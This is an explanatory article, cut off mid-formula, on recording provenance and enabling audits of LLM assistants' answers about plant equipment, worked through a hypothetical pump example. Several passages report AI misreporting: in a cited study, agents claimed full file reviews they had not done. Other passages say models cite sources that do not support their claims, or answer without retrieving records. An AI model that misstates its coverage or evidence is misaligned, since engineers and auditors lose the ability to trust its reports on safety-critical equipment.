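# Provenance and auditability of AI answers about industrial equipment

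## Plant records and the AI assistants that answer from them

Sensors in industrial plants continuously record temperatures, pressures and positions, alarm systems log abnormal conditions, and technicians write up repairs. When a pump fails or a turbine shuts down, engineers read these records to find out why. Some plants now let engineers ask in ordinary language, using an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies. The assistant looks up records and writes an answer, for example that a bearing is wearing out or that a valve stuck. An engineer then has to decide whether to act on it. Months later, an accident investigator may need to establish what the assistant told the engineer and what evidence it used. Whether the investigator can do so depends on the answer's provenance and auditability.

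### One reading's path through the plant

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Engineers commonly describe it with the Purdue model, which dates from the 1990s and sorts a plant's devices into levels, with the machinery at level 0 and the company's business network at levels 4 and 5.

An October 2025 incident at a gas power plant illustrates the levels. A unit tripped, which means its controller shut it down automatically for protection. The trip concerned a bleed valve, which lets air out of the turbine's compressor. In *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, Fu and Gabriel (2026) later replayed the event with the assistant that their employer, the turbine maker GE Vernova, had installed at the plant.

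The valve's position sensor, at level 0, sends its measurement to a controller at level 1. The controller reruns its logic every few tens of milliseconds and compares the measured position with the commanded one. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes how a controller generally takes in measurements, applies a control algorithm and target values called set points, and sends commands to valves, motors and other actuators. In this case the command fell from 100 to 40, but the valve did not move and its measured position stayed near 97. A protection signal for disagreement between the commanded and measured positions triggered the shutdown.

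Readings like this appear on the operators' screens at level 2. The historian, at level 3, is the database that stores the plant's telemetry (time-stamped sensor readings) for years. It files each sensor's readings under a name called a tag. Historians often compress what they store, and a query can return raw values, the last known value, an average, or an estimate between two stored points, so two engineers who look up the valve's position at the same second can get different numbers from the same database.

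The reading has to cross a boundary to reach the business network. NIST advises plants to set their firewalls so that a level 4 machine cannot communicate directly with anything at levels 0 to 2. It also describes one-way gateways, which let data out but not back in. Language models are typically on the business side of the boundary, at levels 4 and 5, according to joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies. There they may work on a copy of data exported from the plant. The copy is often partial, because a historian on the business side tends to hold only some of the plant's tags.

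The GE Vernova installations differ because site policy at the two plants forbids data from leaving. The model, the database and the application therefore all run on one on-site server, with read-only links to the historian and the alarm server.

### Alarms, work orders and failure lists

Telemetry gives values. For what the operators saw, what technicians did and what can go wrong with a machine, an assistant needs other records.

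Under the industry's alarm standards, as summarised in *Alarm Management* by the safety consultancy exida, an alarm must reach the operator, indicate a problem and require a timely response. A pump stopping during normal operation is an event, which the system may log without raising an alarm. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) lists an alarm and event log and an alarm historian among an alarm system's functions. OPC Foundation's *E.2 Terms* defines the log as the short-term store and the alarm history as the long-term one, and each record in them documents a change in an alarm's state. It also defines suppression, which keeps an alarm off the operator's display even though the condition behind it persists. An assistant may therefore need different records to establish whether there was a fault and whether anyone was warned.

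A work order documents one maintenance job. Plants keep work orders and equipment records in a computerized maintenance management system (CMMS). A work order usually lists parts and costs but often omits the reason for the failure, and its description may be a fragment. *Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) gives "Parb.- Dryer elevator brg chng" as typical of a 40-character text field. This entry means that someone changed a bearing on the dryer elevator in the parboiling section of a rice plant.

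In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list in advance how a type of equipment can fail, with the signs and consequences of each failure. The FMEA entries in *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a test environment for industrial AI agents, give the component, the physical mechanism (such as wear or erosion) and the stresses that promote it. An FMEA entry is evidence of what could happen to a type of machine but doesn't record what happened to a particular one, so an answer that cites only the FMEA cites no observation of the machine in question.

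The test environment, for example, holds 2.3 million sensor readings from four chillers and two air-handling units, about 4,200 work orders spanning eleven years, and 53 FMEA entries. Research datasets rarely combine these kinds of records. Of 135 public industrial datasets that Patel and colleagues examined, only one included any work-order or operational context.

### Retrieval and tool calls

A language model on its own has no access to the plant's records. It has only what it learned in training, which may include a great deal about bleed valves in general. Developers connect it to the records in two main ways. In the first, ordinary software searches the records for material relevant to the question and places it in the model's input. In the second, the model itself calls tools, small programs that each perform one kind of lookup. It requests, say, the data for one tag between two times,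 reads the result, and then either makes another request or writes its answer.

One test question by Patel and colleagues asks for the predicted energy consumption of Chiller 9 in the week of 27 April 2020. The assistant must match "energy consumption" to the chiller's power-input sensor, fetch the recent readings and pass them to a forecasting tool. The readings from 20 to 25 April are all 0.0 because the chiller was not running. The assistant should report that the data do not allow a forecast, but one that completes every step without noticing the zeros will still produce a number.

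Raj gives assistants thirteen tools over a maintenance database, using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to call outside software. One tool returns the likely causes of a failure and the work orders that support each cause. Another returns the original CMMS lines for a given work order, so a reader can compare them with the stated causes.

With tool calling, the model decides whether to look anything up. In an early version of their assistant, Fu and Gabriel let the model plan its own lookups in a database of the plant's control logic. Over 40 test questions, each run three times, it made anywhere from 0 to 31 database calls per question, and it occasionally answered without retrieving anything. A reader may not be able to tell this from the wording of the answer. The version now in use always retrieves records. Software sorts each question into one of eight types, with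 the model's help where simple rules fail. Fixed code then fetches the records for that type, and the model explains them. The engineer can inspect the retrieved material alongside the explanation, which can still contain errors, as Fu and Gabriel acknowledge.

Their replay of the valve trip also shows why an assistant may need more than one source. The control logic showed which conditions could have raised the protection signal, but only the historian data identified which of them had occurred.

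### Advice, control and safety

The GE Vernova assistant presents evidence to engineers and cannot write to the control system. In *Narrow and Deep* (2026), LLM agents changed set points on a live plant through a safety layer. Using LLMs for control is currently less common than using them to present evidence. In control rooms, LLMs currently work best as a backup assistant, according to *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026).

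The line between advising on equipment and controlling it is not sharp. *IndustryAssetEQA* (Shyalika, Patel and Sheth, 2026) describes its question-answering system as advisory, but under its deployment plan the system forwards approved recommendations to the plant's maintenance software, where they can become work orders. The model does not operate equipment directly, but a technician may still open up a healthy machine or leave a failing one in service because of its recommendations.

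Being able to check an AI assistant's answer matters most in safety-critical operations, where a fault or a wrong action can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Whether an operation is safety-critical depends on how the equipment is used, not on its type. A wrong answer about whether a pump can run for another week could endanger lives if the pump cools a chemical reactor, but would affect only comfort and cost if it feeds an office building's air conditioning. NIST considers human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations. With an advisory assistant, the person who reads the answer provides that oversight, but can provide little of it without a way to check what the answer is based on.

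### What auditability means

Provenance is a record of which data a claim came from and how they were processed. For the claim that the bleed valve did not move, the record would list the tags for the commanded and measured positions, the telemetry window (the start and end times of the readings) and any averaging.

An answer is auditable if someone who was not present can later check what the answer was, what evidence it was based on and whether that evidence supported it. This requires provenance, but provenance alone is not enough, because a citation is of little use to an auditor if nobody kept the answer or if the cited record has since changed.

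Provenance and auditability differ from explainability, which concerns why a model produced a particular output, though people often confuse them. To check a claim that a valve did not move, an auditor can look at the historian's records without knowing how the model works. A model can also produce a clear account of its reasoning that contains nothing anyone could look up.

An answer can be accurate and still be impossible to audit. Suppose an engineer had asked why the turbine tripped, and an assistant had replied, without querying a database, that the bleed valve had failed to move. The reply would have been correct, but it would have cited no tag, time window or record. An investigator could use the historian to confirm that the valve had failed to move, but could not tell whether the assistant had grounds for its claim or had merely offered a common cause of such trips.

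The opposite case appears among the sample answers that Shyalika and colleagues print. The assistant was asked how many distinct types of error a machine logged between 03:00 on 1 January and 03:00 on 2 January 2015. It answered two and cited the identifier of the stored episode, the names of the two computed values it used, and the file of error records. The reference value is zero, and another sample answer about the same machine and window also has an error count of zero. The discrepancy may just be a slip in preparing the examples. Either way, a reader can catch it by opening the cited error file and counting the types.

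### Three failings and four requirements

Shyalika and colleagues report three recurring failings in maintenance assistants that use language models.

Explanations tend to be generic, describing a textbook failure pattern without connecting it to the sensors or circumstances of the case. For example, an explanation of how bleed valves stick could apply to any turbine with a bleed valve. Answers also rarely cite the time window, sensors, events or maintenance records that support them, so readers usually can't verify their provenance. Claims about what would happen under a different course of action are untestable. An assistant may advise that servicing a part will reduce the risk of failure, but without an explicit model of how the risk changes, readers can't check that advice.

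The paper presents this list more confidently than its evidence supports. The list is based on practitioner feedback, which the paper does not describe, and on published work that is mostly about fabricated or unfaithful statements in machine-written text generally. Engineers who have used such tools will probably recognise all three failures, but the paper gives no count of how often they occur in working plants.

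Shyalika and colleagues derive four requirements from it. Two matter most for auditability, because they help a checker find the data behind an answer. An answer must be time-situated, meaning that it refers explicitly to the relevant telemetry window and machine. It must also be evidence-grounded, with provenance that links its claims to sensors, events, maintenance records and derived features, which are numbers computed from raw readings, such as a mean or a trend.

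The third requirement is that answers be risk-constrained, meaning that any what-if claim or recommended action must come from an explicit probabilistic model of failure risk. In one of the paper's examples, the question is what would have happened if technicians had serviced a component just before the window instead of 477 hours earlier. The model puts the probability of failure at 1.000 without the service and 0.000 with it. Anyone with the model can rerun that calculation, so the claim is testable in a way that "servicing would help" is not. That doesn't make the claim believable, since few real machines go from certain failure to perfect safety after one service. Shyalika and colleagues describe such figures as surrogate estimates, not proven causal effects.

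Finally, answers must be knowledge-grounded, meaning that their explanations agree with what engineers know about how the equipment fails. In the paper's system, that knowledge comes from a structured FMEA covering 63 failure modes. This check helps guard against invented failure mechanisms, but it works at the level of equipment types and, according to the paper, may miss rare failures and the peculiarities of individual machines.

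All four requirements apply to the answer when the assistant gives it. None obliges the plant to keep that answer or to preserve the records as they were when the assistant read them.

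## What a provenance record has to contain

Suppose that on the morning of Monday 9 November 2026 an engineer asks an assistant about a cooling-water pump, P-204. The assistant replies that the drive-end bearing is degrading, its vibration rose 40% in 72 hours, no alarm occurred, technicians last greased it 14 months ago, and the pump can run until Friday. The pump, the reply and all the figures are invented.

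An engineer would probably read the reply as a single judgement. An auditor has to treat it as five claims, because a link to the historian would cover only the one about vibration. *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes an interface for checking answers about research papers, takes the same approach: it splits answers and sources into separate claims and then matches them. For the pump, the records might look like this:

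| Claim | Its provenance record |
|---|---|
| Vibration rose 40% in 72 hours | Asset P-204, drive-end bearing; tag P204-VIB-DE; unit mm/s; window 6 November 06:00 to 9 November 06:00, UTC+1, both ends included; 6 readings of 7 expected; computation (last − first) ÷ first |
| No alarm occurred | Query for every alarm configured on P-204 in the same window; zero rows returned; evidence that the log has no gap; list of suppressed alarms; alarm limits in force |
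| Last greased 14 months ago | Work order 58213, closed 4 September 2025; query for later greasing of the same bearing, zero rows returned |
| It can run until Friday | Risk model and version; input values; probability of failure before 18:00 on 13 November; highest acceptable probability and who set it; assumptions about speed and load |
| The bearing is degrading | Links to the vibration and greasing records; FMEA entry and revision; manual section; a label marking the claim as an inference |

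### A trend needs its formula and baseline

Suppose the historian holds one vibration reading every twelve hours and that the reading at hour 36 is missing:

| Hour | 0 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 60 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration (mm/s) | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

The readings add up to 18.0, so their mean is 18.0 ÷ 6 = 3.0 mm/s. The usual measure of a trend is the slope of the least-squares line, the straight line with the smallest total squared vertical distance from the readings:

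slope = Σ(t − t̄)(v − v̄) ÷ Σ(t − t̄)²

Here t is the hour, v is the reading, and a bar marks a mean. The mean hour is 36, and the hours differ from it by −36, −24, −12, 12, 24 and 36. The readings differ from their mean by −0.5, −0.4, −0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The products of the paired differences add up to 57.6, and the squared hour differences add up to 4,032. The slope is 57.6 ÷ 4,032, or about 0.0143 mm/s per hour, which comes to 1.03 mm/s over the window.

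The assistant's 40% compares the last reading with the first. The fitted line gives a rise of 41%. The average of the last three readings is 25% above the average of the first three. If the pump averaged 3.2 mm/s over the previous month, the latest reading is 9% above that. All four figures are arithmetically correct, but an engineer might act on a 40% rise and not on a 9% one. Without the formula and the baseline, an auditor can't tell which comparison the assistant made.

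The record should also give both the actual and the expected number of readings, so that an auditor can at least see the gap. A program that ignores the timestamps and numbers the readings 0 to 5 gets a slope of 0.217 mm/s per reading. Because of the gap at hour 36, anyone who then assumes twelve hours between readings will overstate the trend by 27%.

### The episode fact

Shyalika and colleagues compute such numbers in advance and store them in records called facts. Each fact covers an episode, meaning one machine over one window. For every sensor it can hold five derived features: the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and least-squares slope. For P-204 these would be 3.0, 0.41, 2.5, 3.5 and 0.0143. The 40% rise isn't among them, so that claim would need a separate computation.

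One printed fact has the identifier pdm_m56_comp3_2015-01-02T03, which encodes the dataset, machine 56, its third component and the hour of the failure. The fact gives the start and end of the window and lists each feature by name and value, such as volt_mean with a value of 169.0608. A provenance block names the source files for telemetry, failures, errors and maintenance, and gives the position of the failure in its file. The fact also has a row number for tracing it to the raw records. Another printed fact also includes counts for its window, which contains 24 telemetry readings, one error and one maintenance event.

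This lets software do some checking. When the model cites a fact, a program confirms that the identifier exists, that the episode contains the cited features, and that any source file and row it gives match the stored ones.

The printed facts have no field for units, time zone or the version of the program that computed the features. They also don't show whether the window includes its first instant. The paper's main text includes both ends of the window, which would give 25 hourly readings, but its appendix excludes the start, which would give 24. The printed count of 24 suggests the program excludes the start, as the appendix does. A sample answer for machine 56 gives a count of 22, so two hourly readings appear to be missing.

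The windows also have a fixed length, which the paper lists as a limitation because slow changes may not fit inside them. Its example command sets the length to 24 hours, so P-204's 72-hour rise would need a longer window or a computation across several facts.

### Showing that no alarm occurred

When the assistant claims that no alarm occurred, it has no alarm record to cite. It can cite only a search that found nothing, and that result is evidence only if the search would have found any alarm that had occurred.

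Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) turn this into a rule in *When Absence Is Evidence*. Let S(q) be the scope of the question and S(E) the scope the evidence covers. A "no" is justified only if the evidence is complete for S(E) and S(q) lies wholly inside S(E). Otherwise the answer is "unknown". For P-204, S(q) is every alarm on the pump during the 72 hours. A complete list of its vibration alarms would be too narrow, since a hot bearing could have raised a temperature alarm. A list of the site's twenty latest alarms might include every type and still leave out an alarm on P-204 from those 72 hours.

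Language models do not apply this rule reliably. Min and colleagues tested three model families on pairs of questions that listed the same facts and differed only in how much the evidence covered. The models often recognised a complete source from an indirect description, but also tended to treat partial sources as complete. Changing the prompt mostly replaced unjustified "no" answers with unnecessary "unknown" ones, or the reverse.

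Storing completeness as data is safer. *Complete Approximations of Incomplete Queries* (2024), a database theory paper, uses table-completeness statements, which are claims that a table contains every row meeting a given condition. A query is complete if it returns the same result from the actual database as it would from an ideal one with nothing missing. For the pump, the statement would be that the alarm log contains every alarm from P-204 during the window. If that is true and a query for those alarms returns no rows, there were no alarms.

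The plant still needs evidence for the statement. Unbroken sequence numbers in the log would help, as would status records showing that the alarm server stayed connected to the controller. Even if the log is complete, a time zone mismatch can cause the search to miss an alarm. If the log uses UTC and the query uses unconverted local time, the search starts an hour late and misses an alarm at 06:20 on 6 November.

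A "no" also depends on which alarms could have gone off. To explain why a row is missing from a query's result, *PUG* (2018) must list the ways the row could have arisen and show why each failed. It relies on the closed-world assumption, under which anything not in the database is false. The equivalent for P-204 is a list of the pump's configured alarms and their limits. If the high-vibration limit is 4.5 mm/s, the whole rise from 2.5 to 3.5 mm/s could happen without triggering an alarm, so the absence of one should give an engineer little reassurance.

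The search tool should write the scope of each search into the record, because models often misreport how much they have looked at. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review, all small enough to fit in the models' input. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, there were some files from which the model did not read a single distinctive line. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. The tasks involved documents and code, so the rates may not carry over to alarm logs, but a model that has searched only two of a plant's three alarm logs could misreport its coverage in the same way.

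The tool should also record whether it cut the results short. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) does not accept a truncated view, or an exploratory search with no matches, as proof that something is absent from the unexamined material. A log protected against alteration can still be incomplete. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) relies on a result by Zhao and colleagues that a record can't prove nothing is missing from it when the party under audit is the only one writing it. For the pump answer, a query log kept by the alarm server would be better evidence than one kept by the assistant alone.

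### Tracing the greasing date through a join

The greasing claim looks like a simple lookup, but the assistant may have to combine tables to answer it. Suppose the CMMS has an equipment table with one relevant row, labelled e1, which lists P-204 as a cooling-water pump. Its work-order table has three rows for the pump:

| Row | Work order | Equipment | Job | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 58213 | P-204 | Grease drive-end bearing | 4 September 2025 |
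| w2 | 54790 | P-204 | Grease drive-end bearing | 11 March 2025 |
| w3 | 60118 | P-204 | Replace seal | 2 February 2026 |

A query for cooling-water pumps with a greasing job on file has to join the tables by matching their rows on equipment name, and it returns P-204. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) describes three ways to record where such a result came from.

Where-provenance identifies the cell from which the database copied a value. If the result includes the date 4 September 2025, that date comes from the "Closed" cell of w1. The name P-204 could come from a cell in the equipment table or from cells in the work-order table, depending on how the programmer wrote the query. Two queries that always return the same results can copy values from different cells, so the record should include the query itself.

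Why-provenance lists each set of rows that is enough on its own to produce the result. P-204 has two such sets, {e1, w1} and {e1, w2}. A plain list of contributing rows, e1, w1 and w2, would not show that only one of the work orders is needed. *Why and Where* (2001) introduced the distinction between why- and where-provenance.

How-provenance, which Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, introduced, writes the derivation as a formula. A join multiplies the labels of the rows it combines, and alternative derivations are added together. The formula for P-204 is

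e1 × w1 + e1 × w2

An auditor can set each sound row to 1 in the formula and each bad row to 0. If work order 58213 belongs to another pump, the formula gives 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, so P-204 stays in the result. If the equipment row is wrong, the formula gives 0 and P-204 is removed. Green and colleagues show that two results can have the same contributing rows but depend on them differently. In one of their examples, both results draw on rows r and s, but the query can derive one from r alone and the other from s alone, so distrusting r affects them differently.

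The assistant, however, gave the date of the latest greasing. If w1 is wrong, the latest date becomes 11 March 2025 and "14 months" becomes almost 20. The value in the claim therefore depends on w1, which the formula above doesn't capture. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) deals with aggregates, which are values computed from many rows, such as sums. It finds that labelling only the rows cannot meet all its requirements, so it also labels the computation of the value.

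Whether a claim about average sensor readings is true can depend on which readings are included. For example, the claim that P-204's mean vibration exceeded 2.8 mm/s is true for all six readings, whose mean is 3.0 mm/s, but false without the last two, when the mean is 2.775 mm/s. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026) studies comparisons of this kind and notes that the aggregated values depend on which rows are present. A plant can keep the query and the individual readings so that an auditor can drop a suspect reading and recompute the mean.

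"Last greased" also implies that nobody has greased the bearing since, so it needs the same evidence of completeness as the alarm claim. The search must also be for the right component. In one fact that Shyalika and colleagues print, technicians did some maintenance on the machine within the 24-hour window, but the failed component had gone 5,520 hours without service.

### A forecast needs a model and its assumptions

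No stored record can confirm that the pump can run until Friday, because the claim depends on a calculation of the risk and a decision about how much risk is acceptable.

The risk model that Shyalika and colleagues use is a multinomial logistic regression, which turns a weighted combination of features into a probability for each possible label: healthy, or one of several kinds of failure. Writing x for the features of an episode, the risk is

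r = 1 − P(healthy | x)

The meaning of r depends on the training data. In the paper's example settings, a failure episode covers the 24 hours up to a failure, and a healthy episode ends at a moment with no failure in the following 24 hours. A low r for P-204 would mean its recent readings resemble those of machines that ran for at least another day. That doesn't cover Friday, which is four days away, so the record has to state the period the model covers. The settings also allow at most 50 healthy episodes per machine. The proportion of failures in the training data partly reflects that cap, so readers can't treat r as a real-world failure rate without further checks.

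For a what-if question, the program replaces a feature with a new value and recalculates r. Shyalika and colleagues state that the method ignores causes the data don't capture and assumes that the learned relation still holds after the change. The program also ignores any feature it doesn't recognise, without warning. If an engineer asked what would happen with P-204 at half speed and the model had no feature for speed, the program would return the same risk, as if slowing the pump made no difference. A record of the substitutions the program made would show that it never changed the speed.

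The program also reports a confidence value:

c = 0.5 + 0.5 × min(1, |r − 0.5| ÷ 0.5)

The confidence is the larger of r and 1 − r, where r is the risk. A risk of 0.97 always comes with a confidence of 0.97, so the confidence is not additional evidence for the risk.

Finally, whether the pump "can run" depends on a risk limit. One of the paper's sample answers recommends a work order because the risk is above 0.50. Whether a limit that high is tolerable depends on what the pump cools, so the record should include the limit and the name of whoever set it.

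### Linking the records

The diagnosis that the bearing is degrading depends on the other claims, so its record has to link to theirs. *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, provides a general vocabulary for such links. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a reading. An activity happens over time and uses or generates entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or running software.

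For P-204, the six readings are entities. The slope calculation is an activity that used them and generated another entity, the slope. Writing the answer is another activity, and it used the slope and the work order. The assistant is the agent for the writing. It acts on behalf of the plant's operator, who keeps some responsibility for the outcome under the standard's definition of delegation. The assistant's prompt template can be recorded as a plan, the standard's term for an intended set of steps.

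The phrase "fixed aspects" matters for plant records. In W3C's example, a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge can be two entities. A work order before and after a correction can also be two entities, and the provenance record should identify the version the assistant read.

The standard also separates use from derivation. An artist may mix a paint and never apply it to the canvas, in which case the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, software may place thirty temperature readings in the model's input next to the vibration data. The log is proof that the temperature readings were available to the model, but not that they affected the diagnosis.

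PROV has no relation for "this evidence supports that claim". *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of record-keeping for AI agents, adds relations for support and contradiction and labels each link by its origin. An instrumented link comes from the software that ran the step, an inferred link from a later judgement by a person or a model, and a declared link from the agent itself. A model's citations are declared links, which the survey ranks as the weakest because a model may cite a passage it did not use. In the pump record, software can log the tag, the window and the queries, while the model's choice of evidence for the diagnosis should be labelled "declared". *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends PROV to workflows that AI agents steer, because earlier extensions lacked the concepts for them.

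### Citing manuals, failure lists and general knowledge

The assistant needs general engineering knowledge to infer from the vibration or the greasing date that a bearing is wearing out. It may take that knowledge from an FMEA, a manual or its own training.

A citation of an FMEA entry needs the entry's identifier and revision, because a looser label can be ambiguous. In one of Shyalika and colleagues' sample answers about machine 56, the failure label comp3 means a rotor or bearing vibration fault. In another answer about the same episode, it means a restriction or valve malfunction that raises discharge pressure. The inconsistency may be another slip in preparing the examples, but a reader who had only "comp3" could not tell whether to inspect the bearing or the valves.

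Fourteen months without grease is evidence of a bearing problem only if the bearing should have been greased sooner, so the diagnosis relies on a greasing interval that the assistant never mentioned. The record should also identify the manual that gives this interval, its revision, the section, and the pump and bearing models the interval applies to.

It is harder to decide how small a passage to cite. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of systems that write from sources, reports that 43% of the studies it covers cite whole documents, 40% paragraphs, 12% sentences and 2% individual tokens, the word fragments that models process. A whole manual is far too much for a hurried engineer to check, so single sentences seem appealing.

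However, models are worse at citing single sentences than longer passages. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four models complete documents divided into chunks of 1 to 32 sentences and had them cite chunks by number. They scored citation quality by combining the relevance of the cited chunks with how fully they supported the statement, and compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. The score was lowest for single-sentence chunks and usually peaked at four to eight sentences. For one 70-billion-parameter model, on statements citing 8 to 15 sentences, it was 0.37 with single sentences and 0.67 with chunks of eight. The correctness of the answers hardly changed with chunk size. A likely reason for the difference in citation quality is that a sentence often depends on its neighbours. For example, "Repeat every 12 months" is useless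 on its own if the previous sentence names the bearing.

The experiment used general documents, such as government reports, and models that are no longer the strongest. Exact quotation has also had mixed results. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), one approach raised a Qwen model's score for finding the right span of text from 6 to 24 but lowered its score for finding the right document from 58 to 49. A Gemma model showed the opposite pattern. For manuals, a reasonable compromise is to have the model cite a paragraph and to highlight the key line for the reader.

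Telemetry largely avoids this trade-off, because software can record the exact tag, time window and query without the model having to choose a passage. A work-order description is usually short enough to cite in full.

Statements drawn from the model's background knowledge have no passage to cite. A model may have learned from thousands of texts that bearings wear faster without grease, but it can't reliably identify which of them produced a given sentence. Shyalika and colleagues instruct the model to use only the evidence supplied, which discourages it from using background knowledge but can't guarantee that it won't. If the assistant relies on background knowledge, the record should label the statement as uncited general knowledge and give the model's name and version. If someone later finds a manual section that agrees, they can add it as support, with a note that the assistant did not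 consult it when it answered.

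## When the cited evidence supports the claim

The diagnosis of pump P-204 could have a complete provenance record and still be wrong. An auditor who opens the records has four separate tests to apply:

| Test | Question | For "the bearing is degrading" |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is the cited record there? | The historian has readings for the cited tag and window |
| Match | Do the values in the answer agree with the record? | The readings do rise from 2.5 to 3.5 mm/s |
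| Support | Does the record, read correctly, give sufficient reason to accept the claim? | A 40% rise may or may not be enough to diagnose wear |
| Faithfulness | Did the answer in fact depend on the record? | The model might have blamed the bearing without the readings |

Existence, match and support are progressively stricter tests of how an answer relates to the records. Anyone with the answer and the records can apply them, even without access to the model. Faithfulness instead concerns how the model arrived at the answer, which no one can determine just by reading the answer.

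AI answers often cite real sources that don't support their claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with web links and then checked the links against the sentences that cited them. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. More searching made this worse for GPT-5.4, whose share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% as the limit on its tool calls rose from 2 to 150. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the language model that judged support counted uncertain cases as failures, and the software applied a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it.

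### Three automatic checks

Shyalika and colleagues use three automatic measures of how well an answer uses its evidence.

The check described above, called Prov.OK, tests whether the cited episode and features exist and whether any cited file and row match the stored ones. It doesn't compare values, so an answer that cited the mean vibration but misstated it by a factor of ten would pass.

The entailment check relies on a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another. Software splits the explanation into sentences and gives each one to the NLI model, together with the episode data and FMEA knowledge from the assistant's prompt. The score is

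entailment pass rate = sentences with an entailment probability of at least 0.80 ÷ all sentences

If four sentences have probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.79 and 0.40, the score is 0.5. Each probability is the classifier's confidence that the evidence implies the sentence, not the chance that a bearing is failing. The evidence includes everything in the prompt, whether or not the answer cites it, so a sentence can pass because of a record the reader never sees.

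For claim precision, software extracts individual claims from the explanation, such as the value of a feature or a link between a failure and a symptom. It then looks each one up in the stored episodes and the FMEA:

claim precision = validated claims ÷ extracted claims

This covers the match test, as well as support where the FMEA lists the relevant link. It gives a trivial claim the same weight as the diagnosis and can't penalise an answer for omissions.

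The paper describes entailment and claim precision as measures of "explanation faithfulness", but both measure agreement with the evidence. Neither can show whether the model's answer depended on that evidence.

### One episode, five answers

The paper's appendix has enough detail to try these checks by hand. It prints a stored episode for machine 56, covering the 24 hours to 03:00 on 2 January 2015, along with five questions and answers about it and a sample prompt. A deterministic program, not a language model, built the five answers from the stored data. Experts validated items of this kind, and Shyalika and colleagues use them as the answer key for grading models. Any error in the five answers is therefore a mistake in the key or the appendix, not something a language model made up.

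| Question | Answer | Existence (Prov.OK) | Match | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why does the episode have the label comp3? | Three voltage features fit this failure | Pass | Pass | Fail: the failure profile names vibration, not voltage |
| What was the average vibration? | 39.26 | Pass | Pass: the reference is 39.2568 | Pass, for the 22 readings present |
| How many types of error occurred? | 2 | Depends on how the program compares files | Fail: the reference is 0 | Fail, if the reference is right |
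| What if technicians had serviced comp3 just before? | Risk falls from 1.000 to 0.000 | Pass | Pass | Pass only as a statement about the risk model |
| Should the plant open a work order? | Yes, and check the valves | Pass | Pass: the risk of 1.00 exceeds the limit of 0.50 | Depends on what comp3 means |

The diagnosis cites correct values for the voltage's mean, standard deviation and minimum, but they don't support it. The attached failure profile describes a rotor or bearing vibration fault and lists vibration as the associated sensor. The cited features are the first three in the episode's list, which suggests that the program chose them by position rather than relevance. According to the explanation, they also "deviate from normal thresholds", but the item contains no thresholds. The explanation also refers to a compressor's failure modes, although comp3 is the machine's third component.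 Someone may have expanded the abbreviation wrongly, since the sample prompt also refers to "compressor 3".

Claim precision would overstate the support for the diagnosis here. Suppose the software extracts five claims: the three voltage values, the deviation from normal and the link to compressor failures. If it validates only the values, the score is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60. If the answer also gave the voltage's maximum and trend, and the software validated both, the score would rise to 5 ÷ 7 = 0.71, but the diagnosis would be no better supported.

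The work-order answer and the sample prompt use comp3 in its other sense, a restriction that raises discharge pressure. The episode's mean vibration (39.26) and mean pressure (124.67) bear on which sense applies, but the diagnosis cites neither. The appendix's other episode, attributed there to a rotor or bearing vibration fault, has a mean vibration of 49.66 and a mean pressure of 99.82. Machine 56 therefore looks more like a case of restricted flow. The comparison is weak evidence, because the machines are different models and neither episode is a healthy baseline. Still, an engineer would learn more from machine 56's mean vibration and pressure than from the three numbers in the answer.

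Prov.OK would not detect the mistake in the error count. It is unclear whether a claim-precision check would, because the printed episode omits the stored count. If the stored value is 2, the check would pass an answer that contradicts the reference. Prov.OK might reject the answer for an unrelated reason, because the answer cites the error file, which the episode lists in a separate field from its main source, the telemetry file. A strict comparison with the main source would reject this more useful citation. It would pass the what-if answer, which cites the telemetry file for the hours since maintenance, although that figure comes from the maintenance records.

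The average vibration is the most reliable of the five answers, but two of the window's 24 hourly readings are missing. If those two averaged 60, the true mean would be 41.0, which is close to the reported average. Missing readings could matter more if they hid a peak, because the FMEA lists high peaks as a sign of a vibration fault. None of the three checks compares the number of readings with the number expected.

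### What-if claims

The program's answer to a what-if question includes the change in estimated risk:

Δr = r_after − r_before

A negative Δr means the estimated risk falls. Shyalika and colleagues report that the risk falls from 1.0 to 0.000009256 when the program resets the hours since comp3's last maintenance from 477 to 0. Δr is therefore about −0.99999.

The printed figures reveal how steep the model is. In a logistic regression, each unit of a feature shifts the logarithm of the ratio between two labels' probabilities by a fixed amount. The work-order answer puts the probability of "healthy" at 1.15 × 10⁻⁴³ before the change. If the same fitted model produced both answers, then

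ln(P(comp3) ÷ P(healthy))

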